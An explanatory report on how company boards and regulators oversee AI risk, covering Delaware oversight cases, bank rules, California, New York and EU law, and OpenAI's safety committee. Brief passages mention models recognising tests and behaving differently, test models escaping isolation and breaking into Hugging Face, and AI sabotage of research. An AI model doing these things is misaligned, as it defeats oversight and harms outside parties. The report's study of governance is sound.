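# How company boards review AI risk: quarterly reviews and detailed examinations of single systems

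## What is a board-level review of AI risk?

In a board-level review of AI risk, a company's directors examine the harm that its AI systems could do and what its managers are doing to prevent it. Directors hold such reviews at the companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and also at banks, insurers and other firms that buy their AI from other companies. The directors read the material managers send them, ask questions, and then accept, change or refuse the managers' proposals, but they do not run tests or write software themselves.

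### What a board does and what it leaves to managers

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing it. Managers run the company day to day, under a chief executive whom the board appoints and can remove. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015) is a non-binding international standard that governments last revised in 2023. It also assigns the board the jobs of guiding strategy, overseeing large spending and acquisitions, and deciding what types and degree of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals, which is usually called the company's risk appetite. The law adds other duties, which differ from country to country.

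Nearly everything else belongs to management, and the board sees it in summary if at all. So a board will seldom choose a particular test or a particular filter for an AI model. It can ask whether the remaining danger is one it agreed to run, hold back money, block a release where the company's rules reserve that decision to it, or in the last resort replace the chief executive. (Some countries divide the work between a supervisory board of outsiders and a management board of executives. "Board" here means whichever body monitors management.)

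Much of the detailed work happens in committees, small groups of directors who each take one subject. Most boards of US public companies have eight to twelve directors and three or four committees, according to Jones (2025), in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. The first three committees cover audit, pay and nominations. A separate risk committee is rare outside finance. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025) found one at 11% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, but at 57% of the financial companies in it. AI therefore tends to be assigned to a committee that already has other work. Nearly half of the boards of the 100 largest US companies have assigned AI to a specific committee, such as audit or governance, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). Under the OECD principles, a committee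 monitors and advises, but the whole board remains responsible for the decision unless the law provides otherwise.

Frontier developers do not always give their boards a clear part in decisions about AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 developers' published safety policies, found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. The chief executive usually kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead. The assessment scored documents, so a developer whose board is active in practice but not mentioned in its policy would have scored badly.

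### Why directors know less than managers

Most directors are outsiders with other commitments. Spencer Stuart counted 86% of S&P 500 directors as independent of management, and these independent directors sat on an average of 2.1 public company boards. S&P 500 boards met an average of 7.1 times in the year, and about a third met five times or fewer. In Spencer Stuart's (2024) survey of US directors, those at public companies reported spending 242 hours a year, or about six working weeks, on board work, including travel and preparation. Those at private companies reported 148 hours. Directors also use this time for strategy, accounts, pay and choosing the next chief executive, and 41% of respondents wanted more time to discuss AI.

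Managers work inside the company all year, and they also write the papers that the board reads. *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards* (Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan, 2017) defines information asymmetry as the difference between the company-specific information that management has and what reaches the board. The gap exists partly because forty pages from a testing team may reach the board as one slide, and partly because managers decide what goes on that slide. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for the US directors' association NACD, warns against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set its terms. Directors who must rely on top management for information may also defer more readily to the chief executive, according to FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*.

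Researchers disagree about how much harm is done by the gap between what directors and managers know. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, in a 2008 study summarised in the magazine strategy+business, found that independent directors can measurably improve a company's performance if they can easily get information about it. Kirwan and colleagues argue instead that the gap makes accountability possible, because an outsider's questions force managers to explain themselves, and a director who knew everything that managers know would have nothing important left to ask.

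This argument has some merit, but it depends on the outsider being able to tell a good answer from a poor one. A retired finance chief can usually do that with questions about debt, but may have no way of knowing whether a laboratory has given a complete answer about its tests of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons.

Boards have some ways to narrow the information gap between directors and management. The OECD principles suggest giving outside directors direct access to staff such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and letting them take independent advice at the company's expense. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, expects AI to narrow the gap too, by giving directors analytical tools that only management used to have. That may happen for questions that company documents can answer, but an AI tool that reads the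 board papers still depends on which papers management chose to supply. Jørgensen also cites a July 2026 finding that nearly half of public companies had not yet formally enabled AI for board work.

### Three kinds of session

Boards look at AI risk in three settings, which differ in how much they cover and in how much time the directors have.

The recurring review covers all of a company's AI risks together, usually at a scheduled meeting of the board or a committee. Managers report what has changed since the last review, including new systems, incidents, test results and overdue repairs. In a 2025 NACD survey cited by Sandlin and colleagues, more than 62% of directors said their boards set aside agenda time for AI, though that time covers strategy and spending as well as risk. A recurring review helps directors notice trends and decide what to examine more closely, but it is poorly suited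 to judging a single system, which may get one line in a table.

In a deep dive, the directors examine one AI system in detail. They see the evidence behind the summary, such as how the testers worked and which safeguards failed, and may hear from the testers or an outside expert. They then form a view on whether the system is safe enough to build, release or keep using, and on what conditions.

A board holds an urgent meeting when a decision can't wait, such as when a model is ready for release and a competitor's is already out, or when a system in use has caused harm. Directors have days or hours, and the papers may be incomplete. Company boards have long had ways to handle urgent matters, including special committees that they form for a single matter and then dissolve. A board that has already examined the system in detail is probably much better prepared, since one evening is too short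 to learn what an evaluation measures and also weigh its result.

### From a test result to a release decision

The papers for all of these sessions use the same few technical terms, which are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron (Heron and all the numbers about it are invented). A model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is the model plus the software around it, such as a chat window.

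Before finishing Heron, the developer published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. At least 12 companies had published or announced such frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of the measures in them were voluntary. Heron's framework contains a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Real thresholds are worded similarly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, quotes one from the developer Anthropic that refers to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". METR found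 capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies it compared.

The developer runs a model evaluation to learn whether Heron has reached the threshold. A model evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The testers choose an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Both groups plan the same laboratory procedure. The internet group gets 20% of the steps right and the Heron group gets 45%. The developer had decided in advance that a doubling would count as significant help, so Heron has crossed the threshold.

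The framework now requires safeguards, measures that lower the risk from a model. The developer trains Heron to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter that blocks dangerous exchanges. It also tightens security around Heron's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run Heron without the filter. Then a red team, a group that acts as an attacker, tries to get dangerous help from Heron. Refusal training alone stops 90 of every 100 attempts, and the filter alone stops 97.

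Residual risk is the risk left after the safeguards. Even in this simple case, calculating it requires an assumption about how the safeguards fail. If the two fail independently, the share of attempts that beat both is 10% × 3%, or 0.3% (3 in 1,000). But if every trick that beats the filter also beats the refusal training, the share is 3% (30 in 1,000). A board paper could report the lower figure in good faith and be wrong by a factor of ten. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, so the directors would also need to estimate how many people might try and what a successful attempt could do.

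When the developer releases Heron, it publishes a system card, a document that reports the evaluations and safeguards. The card may contain every number above, but somebody still has to decide whether 3 in 1,000, or 30, is acceptable. That decision should follow from the risk appetite the board has set, but Bengio and colleagues observe that companies often set their tolerance for AI risk implicitly, through policies and habits. The directors may then apply a limit that nobody has written down.

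### Building a model and buying one

The board of Heron's developer has to ask whether the company should train such a model and, once it exists, whether to release it. It can press for a delay, for release to vetted customers only, or for a halt to work on the next model. Published policies provide a basis for such steps. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. If the board makes the wrong decision, many of the people harmed will never have dealt with the company.

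Suppose a bank pays for access to Heron to summarise loan applications and draft replies to customers. Its directors have no say over Heron's training or release, and the biological threshold matters little for loan applications. They need to know whether the bank can rely on a supplier's system for this work. Sandlin and colleagues describe several ways in which AI bought from a supplier differs from ordinary software. It can give different answers to identical inputs. Some faults appear only at scale, or get worse as real cases drift away from its training data. The buyer may be unable to audit or explain a decision, and if it follows its ordinary purchasing process, it may accept the supplier's claims about accuracy without checking them.

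Heron's system card will probably not mention loan files, so the bank must test the model on its own past cases. It can also keep a person in charge of each lending decision, or choose another supplier. The bank first has to know where it uses AI, including features that suppliers have switched on in software it already owns. Only 21% of boards in the NACD survey reported an audit to find out where their companies use AI.

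Despite their differences, both boards must judge evidence that they cannot produce and may not be able to understand. The developer's directors cannot rerun the uplift study, and the bank's directors cannot look inside the model. Directors also depend on other people's work for the company's accounts, but an external auditor checks those figures against established standards. For AI, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision to accept a risk. They also found that major release decisions rest partly on evaluations whose validity is hard to judge. Models increasingly detect some tests and behave differently during them, and a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low.

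The OECD principles advise that where a company relies on complex risk models, its directors should know the models' possible shortcomings. This advice was meant for financial and similar models, but it also applies to AI. A director who learns that Heron's users got 45% of the steps right also needs to know how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation) and whether Heron showed any sign of recognising the test.

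## What does the law require boards to review, and how often?

Few laws specify what directors should ask about a test result. Most legal duties that bear on AI risk require a company either to have some way of getting bad news to its directors or to report regularly to a regulator. Banking rules are the most prescriptive, since they set how often directors must meet and who must report to them. The newer AI laws also set deadlines, but mostly for what a company sends to the government.

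### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts decide much of what American directors owe their companies. The duty of oversight goes back to *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), in which shareholders had sued the directors of Caremark, a health-care company. Investigators had spent four years on alleged violations of health-care law by Caremark's employees. In deciding whether to approve a settlement of the lawsuit, Allen, who headed Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, explained when directors are liable for wrongdoing that they neither ordered nor knew about.

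The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) as a two-part test. Directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a system that reports problems to them, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore what it reports, including warning signs that lawyers call red flags. In both cases, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness. Delaware also lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for decisions made in bad faith.

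The Supreme Court's ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill* shows what kind of facts can meet the first part of the test. The case arose from a listeria outbreak in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Three people died, and the company recalled everything it had sold. A lower court dismissed the shareholders' claim, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it. Nothing had been proved yet; at this stage, a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach.

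Food safety was Blue Bell's most important compliance issue, but the board had no committee on it, according to the law firm Willkie (2019). The Supreme Court also noted that the board had no schedule for considering food safety, such as quarterly or twice a year. According to a summary on Mondaq, inspections before the outbreak had found increasingly serious deficiencies, but the board's records contained no sign that directors had discussed them. Managers had given the board some favourable news about food safety but withheld unfavourable reports.

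Blue Bell's directors argued that the board did not need to monitor food safety itself because government inspectors visited the company's plants regularly. The court disagreed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes its reply that nominal compliance with regulations "does not imply that the board implemented a system" of its own. An AI developer's board might try the same argument, but on the court's reasoning, filing every report a regulator asks for does not show that the directors oversee safety.

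### Boeing had a risk process, but not for aircraft safety

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor had pushed the nose of the plane down. Zurn (2021), in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed the shareholders' claim to go ahead on both parts of the test. On the facts alleged, the directors had set up no reporting system for aircraft safety and had ignored a warning sign.

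The ruling is useful to other boards because Boeing had many procedures for handling risk. Its audit committee reviewed the company's main strategic, operational and compliance risks every year and reported them to the full board, and the chief executive sent directors a monthly business summary. But these procedures dealt mainly with production and money. No committee's charter mentioned aircraft safety, and the audit committee did not discuss the safety of the 737 MAX from its development to its grounding. In December 2018, weeks after the first crash, the compliance chief's update to the committee still did not list product safety as a compliance risk.

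Boeing's directors heard presentations about safety, but these concerned injuries to workers in the company's own operations. An AI company's board could make the same mistake if it counted sessions on data privacy or office use of chatbots as reviews of whether the company's models were dangerous.

Boeing also had an internal Safety Review Board that received employees' concerns about its aircraft, but it had no link to the directors, so middle managers dealt with those concerns. Three people present when the directors approved development of the 737 MAX in August 2011 recalled that nobody asked whether fitting larger engines to the old design would be safe. The directors then gave the chief executive authority over the final specifications without requiring him to come back to them. By contrast, Zurn noted that the shareholders had listed six airlines with board-level safety committees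 or controls.

Boeing's directors later agreed to settle the case for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. There was no trial, so no court decided whether they had breached their duty.

### Why most oversight claims fail

Allen himself called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, and *Caremark Claims And California* (Allen Matkins, 2018) reports that defendants like to quote the line. The two successes are exceptions, and Jones Day did not read Marchand as a major change in the law.

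Part of the difficulty is procedural. The claim belongs to the company, which suffered the loss, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. To take that decision away from the board, shareholders must show through specific facts that a majority of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, and they must do so before a trial, largely from the company's own records. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents, and Zurn inferred that if those documents contained nothing in the directors' favour on a point, no such evidence existed. The outcome can therefore depend on the board's minutes. Directors who put AI risk on the agenda every quarter, received a report and recorded a discussion would probably defeat a claim that they had no system for overseeing it, even if the report was poor.

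The courts also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk that turns out badly. In the 2009 Citigroup case, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that directors had failed to oversee the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, because judging how much risk to take is a board's ordinary work. Releasing a dangerous AI model could be treated as either. One argument for liability is that safety is as central to a frontier developer as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell, and the developer has usually said so in its own safety framework. One argument against is that food and aircraft makers worked under detailed safety laws that had existed for decades, whereas an AI developer may cause great harm without breaking any rule written for AI. California's law on frontier models has weakened that objection, but the leading judgments are about ice cream and aircraft, so applying them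 to AI is so far an argument by analogy.

Another limit is that shareholders sue after the company has lost money, and any damages go to the company rather than to the people its product hurt. The Boeing ruling was one of a series in which courts let claims proceed after what *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) calls a "corporate trauma" involving product safety. Fear of being sued may well lead directors to set up a review beforehand, but no official checks that they have.

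### Banks have a quarterly duty

The US Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), part of Regulation YY, requires bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets to have a board committee that deals only with risk. The committee must meet at least quarterly, keep full records of its proceedings, including its decisions, and report directly to the board. A neighbouring part of the regulation (2023) sets similar quarterly duties for somewhat smaller groups, and the wording was still in place in February 2026, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

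The rule also deals with the directors' dependence on management. The chief risk officer, who oversees the bank's risk limits and tests its controls, must send the committee a report at least every quarter. This officer answers to both the committee and the chief executive, and must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in the bank's controls. The bank must set the officer's pay in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of risk. The committee's chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years or be a close relative of a recent senior executive. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

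No AI law discussed below gives directors anything as specific as this second reporting line. A frontier developer could adopt it voluntarily by having its head of safety report to a board committee as well as to the chief executive. But Regulation YY covers risk in general, and the expert it requires on the committee needs to know about financial risk, so a committee could comply without including anyone who understands language models.

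For the models themselves, banks relied on guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in 2011. The supervisors asked directors to make sure that the risk from models stayed within the limits they were willing to accept. On April 17, 2026, the supervisors replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Its section on roles and responsibilities does not mention directors. The new guidance also sets no fixed interval for review, because the timing of checks depends on the model and its use.

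The new text keeps the most useful idea in the old one, effective challenge. This means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults in a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. Someone who lacks any one of these cannot provide effective challenge, such as an outside expert whom managers can ignore or a powerful director who cannot follow the analysis.

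The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because the supervisors regard both as new and fast-changing. For the bank that bought Heron, the guidance therefore covers its old statistical model for predicting whether a customer will repay a loan, but not Heron, which summarizes the same customer's application. The supervisors still expect the bank to use its general risk practices to determine what controls Heron needs. The guidance is also advisory, so supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

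In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. OCC (2026) instructs examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), boards and senior managers "may" set one and receive information on important uses of AI. The framework creates no new expectations for banks. One argument for this approach is that a bad loan decision is a credit problem whether a person or Heron made it. The drawback is that faults in one AI system could appear in a board's papers as separate small problems in credit, compliance and operations.

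### What the AI laws ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing, among other things, its internal governance practices for ensuring that the framework is carried out. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, as the National Law Review explains.

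Developers often use a model on their own code and research before releasing it to the public, and a system card published at release comes too late for that period. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default interval is three months, but a developer can propose a different schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives the wording as every three months "or other reasonable timeframe", and an analysis for the California Legislature also records this alternative. This duty does not require directors to read the summary before the developer sends it.

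The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does mention directors in its rules on employees who raise concerns. A large developer must let staff who work on the most serious risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. It must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone a report accuses. This would have closed one of the gaps at Boeing, where employees' concerns stopped at middle management. But directors don't have to discuss what they receive. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

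New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature passed a first version in 2025, then repealed and replaced it. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law. It too requires companies to have a framework that covers internal governance and to review it at least once a year. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, companies must also send summaries of risk from internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months. None of these duties gives the board a specific task.

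Some of New York's deadlines are much shorter than a quarter. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a limit described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A board that meets every three months will usually learn of such an incident after the state does, unless the company has a separate rule for alerting directors. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The state opened its registration portal in November. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney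 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law.

Illinois has its own law, which takes effect in 2027, but the state laws may change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress put forward in June 2026, which would override state AI laws for three years. OpenAI's board also works under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that don't bind other developers.

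The European Union comes closest to giving the board of an AI developer a defined job. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to assign oversight of these risks to a committee of the "management body in its supervisory function" (in a US company, the board) or to another suitable independent body. A member of the executive team should support and monitor the work, and someone should provide assurance to the overseers. The chapter asks companies to review their framework for managing these risks at least every 12 months and generally to update the report on their most capable models every six months, but it sets no minimum number of board meetings.

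| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it give the board a task? | Interval | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware duty of oversight | Directors of Delaware companies | Yes | None fixed, though the lack of any schedule can count against directors | Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf |
| Regulation YY | Large US bank holding companies | Yes, through a risk committee | Meetings and risk officer's reports at least quarterly | Supervisory orders or fines |
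| 2026 model-risk guidance | Nobody; aimed at banks with over $30 billion in assets | Not in its section on roles | Depends on the model | No criticism for departing from the guidance alone |
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | Directors must receive employees' reports | Employees' reports quarterly; internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; framework yearly | Up to $1 million per violation |
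| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Not in its framework or reporting duties | Internal-use summaries every three months; framework yearly | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code, safety chapter | Companies that sign it | Yes, oversight by a committee or another independent body | Framework yearly; reports on top models generally every six months | None under the code itself; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

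### Receiving a report and understanding it

A company could meet every deadline in the table even if its directors do not understand what they receive. Boeing's engineering analysis of the 737 MAX shows why that matters. Internal studies had concluded that a failure of the plane's software could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to recognise it and respond. The analysts then rated a hazardous event as almost inconceivable because they assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, a figure that later proved to be far too low.

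If Boeing had had a safety committee that met every quarter, its papers might well have included the rating but not the assumption behind it. The directors would have been misled about the aircraft even though their reporting system was working. To avoid this, one of them would have had to ask how quickly real pilots respond to an alarm. Heron's board is in the same position when it reads that only 3 in 1,000 attempts get past the safeguards, because that figure holds only if the two safeguards fail independently.

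Delaware law does little to make directors ask questions. They have a duty to inform themselves before making a decision, but they may rely in good faith on reports from managers and experts, and companies can exempt them from damages for carelessness. Directors can also breach their duty of oversight by consciously ignoring a warning, but they can't do that if they don't recognise the warning. A board that fails to understand its papers is therefore less likely to be held liable than one that understands them and does nothing.

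Courts have reasons not to examine how well each director understood a technical report. They would be judging with hindsight, and capable people might refuse to serve. Regulators can question directors' understanding with less at stake for individual directors, as an Australian regulator has done in a letter about how well boards understand AI. Regulation YY goes further by requiring expertise on the committee, though one member with a background in financial risk is enough.

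## How do the boards of the leading AI companies receive and decide on risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set out in writing what information their directors receive and what the directors can decide. At OpenAI, a committee of directors oversees major releases and can stop them. At Anthropic, two executives decide and then tell the directors, whose approval they need in only one kind of case. OpenAI has made promises about its committee to two state attorneys general, whereas Anthropic's arrangements come from a voluntary policy that its board can change.

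### How a test result reaches OpenAI's directors

In the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023), OpenAI gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which runs evaluations, forecasts risks and sends regular reports to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. Under the April 2025 version, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved any safety concerns.

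Suppose OpenAI had built Heron, the invented model from the earlier example. The testers would report that it had crossed the biological threshold and that 3 in 1,000 attempts got past its safeguards. The advisory group might doubt that figure and recommend delaying Heron's release for another round of test attacks. OpenAI's executives could reject that advice. The SSC would then be the first body outside management able to overrule them, but its members would have to know that the advisory group had objected.

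OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model, so oversight has to start well before launch.

According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. Its members also have contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, so a tester can tell a director what a summary left out. But OpenAI promised only "regular engagement", which is weaker than a bank risk officer's duty to report to the risk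 committee.

### Why the chief executive left the committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next frontier model. OpenAI (2024) named four directors as members: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board.

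Its members knew OpenAI's models well, but several were judging their own work. This is close to the "circular governance" that the NACD's guide warns directors about.

In September 2024 OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. The new list of members did not include Altman or the five employees. The committee also gained authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release.

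The change made the committee more independent, but it also removed the people who knew the tests best. A head of security who is not on the committee has to wait for an invitation before correcting a misleading summary. Kolter's background makes up for some of the lost expertise, at least in machine learning. It remained unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the full board, which still included Altman, disagreed.

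### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware largely settled that question in October 2025. OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in 2015, wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. California's attorney general supervises charities, and Delaware's represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. Both agreed not to object to the new structure in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the commitments made to California, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises those made to Delaware, which are very similar.

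The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The SSC remains a committee of the foundation. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Executives therefore can't overcome an objection just by showing that the model met the framework's requirements. For example, the committee could stop Heron simply because it distrusted the 3-in-1,000 figure.

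The agreements also require the company's directors and the members of the SSC to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and they may not consider shareholders' financial interests. A director could not properly argue for releasing Heron because a delay would cost the company sales. But the same director could still raise commercial concerns as arguments about the mission, such as that a delay would let a less careful competitor set the pace, or that the sales would pay for safety research.

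The SSC's chair must sit on the foundation's board and may not sit on the company's board. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives everything the company's directors regularly get, plus any other safety information they see.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, found that every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so no other committee member is as independent of the company. Directors with both roles know the business well and don't need a second set of briefings, but they are responsible for the company's growth on one board and for restraining it on the other. The agreements required OpenAI to have at least one more foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the campaign reported that OpenAI had not named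 one and that two new directors had joined both boards.

### Does OpenAI need the committee's approval?

OpenAI's documents leave some doubt about whether each major release needs the SSC's agreement or can go ahead unless the committee objects. Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership decides and the committee oversees. However, the California Attorney General's memorandum refers to a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with existing practice. That phrase could mean that the committee can veto those actions or that it must approve them first.

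The difference matters most when directors are short of time. A release can go ahead while committee members are still reading if they have only a veto, but it must wait for them if the company needs their approval. Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, which Not For Private Gain quotes, suggests that OpenAI's practice is closer to requiring approval. He said the committee had sometimes delayed models by asking for more data before its "final review". His description of past practice is weaker evidence than the contract, but OpenAI had not published the contract by September 2026 or explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security".

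The SSC's authority would be hard to remove quietly, whatever its exact scope. The foundation must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to that authority, and a court in San Francisco can hear disputes. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent. Senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum sets no minimum number of meetings for the SSC.

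### An old framework and a new kind of model

The SSC's main written standard, the Preparedness Framework, is older than these agreements. OpenAI announced this version in April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. It was still the latest version in September 2026, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain, which complained that it reflects neither the separation of foundation and company nor the committee's power to require safeguards.

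In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU code, although OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Under the new document, the company presents material changes to it to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for its models in the EU. The Irish board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Two boards can therefore have responsibilities for the same model, and the document contains no procedure for a disagreement between them. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework on who governs individual releases.

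The newer framework includes one tool that directors at any company could use. When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. For Heron, one such condition might be the discovery of a trick that gets past both the filter and the refusal training. A director who had seen that condition would know to ask at every later meeting whether anyone had found such a trick.

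In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some training, a hold on the largest planned training run and changes to the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

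OpenAI estimated that monitoring, just one of the new safeguards, added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Boards routinely approve or at least question decisions of this size, but OpenAI's announcement mentions neither the board nor the SSC. An outsider can't tell whether directors demanded the pause, approved it or heard about it later.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after delaying parts of its development and release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It was the first model the company had rated Critical. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level, because the existing text did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra, including stricter isolation and wider monitoring, but chose them while preparing that model.

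This order of events makes the SSC's work harder. If managers list the required safeguards before they know a model's test results, the committee can check the release against the list. If they write the list while preparing for the launch, the committee also has to judge whether the list is long enough. The attorneys general left the SSC free to demand more, but a committee of part-time directors, with no publicly known staff of its own, may struggle to work out what else to demand.

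### How a test result reaches Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's main review is a regular Risk Report on the overall catastrophic risk from its models. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company publishes the report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model, as well as models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones, such as the risk that an AI system sabotages the company's research.

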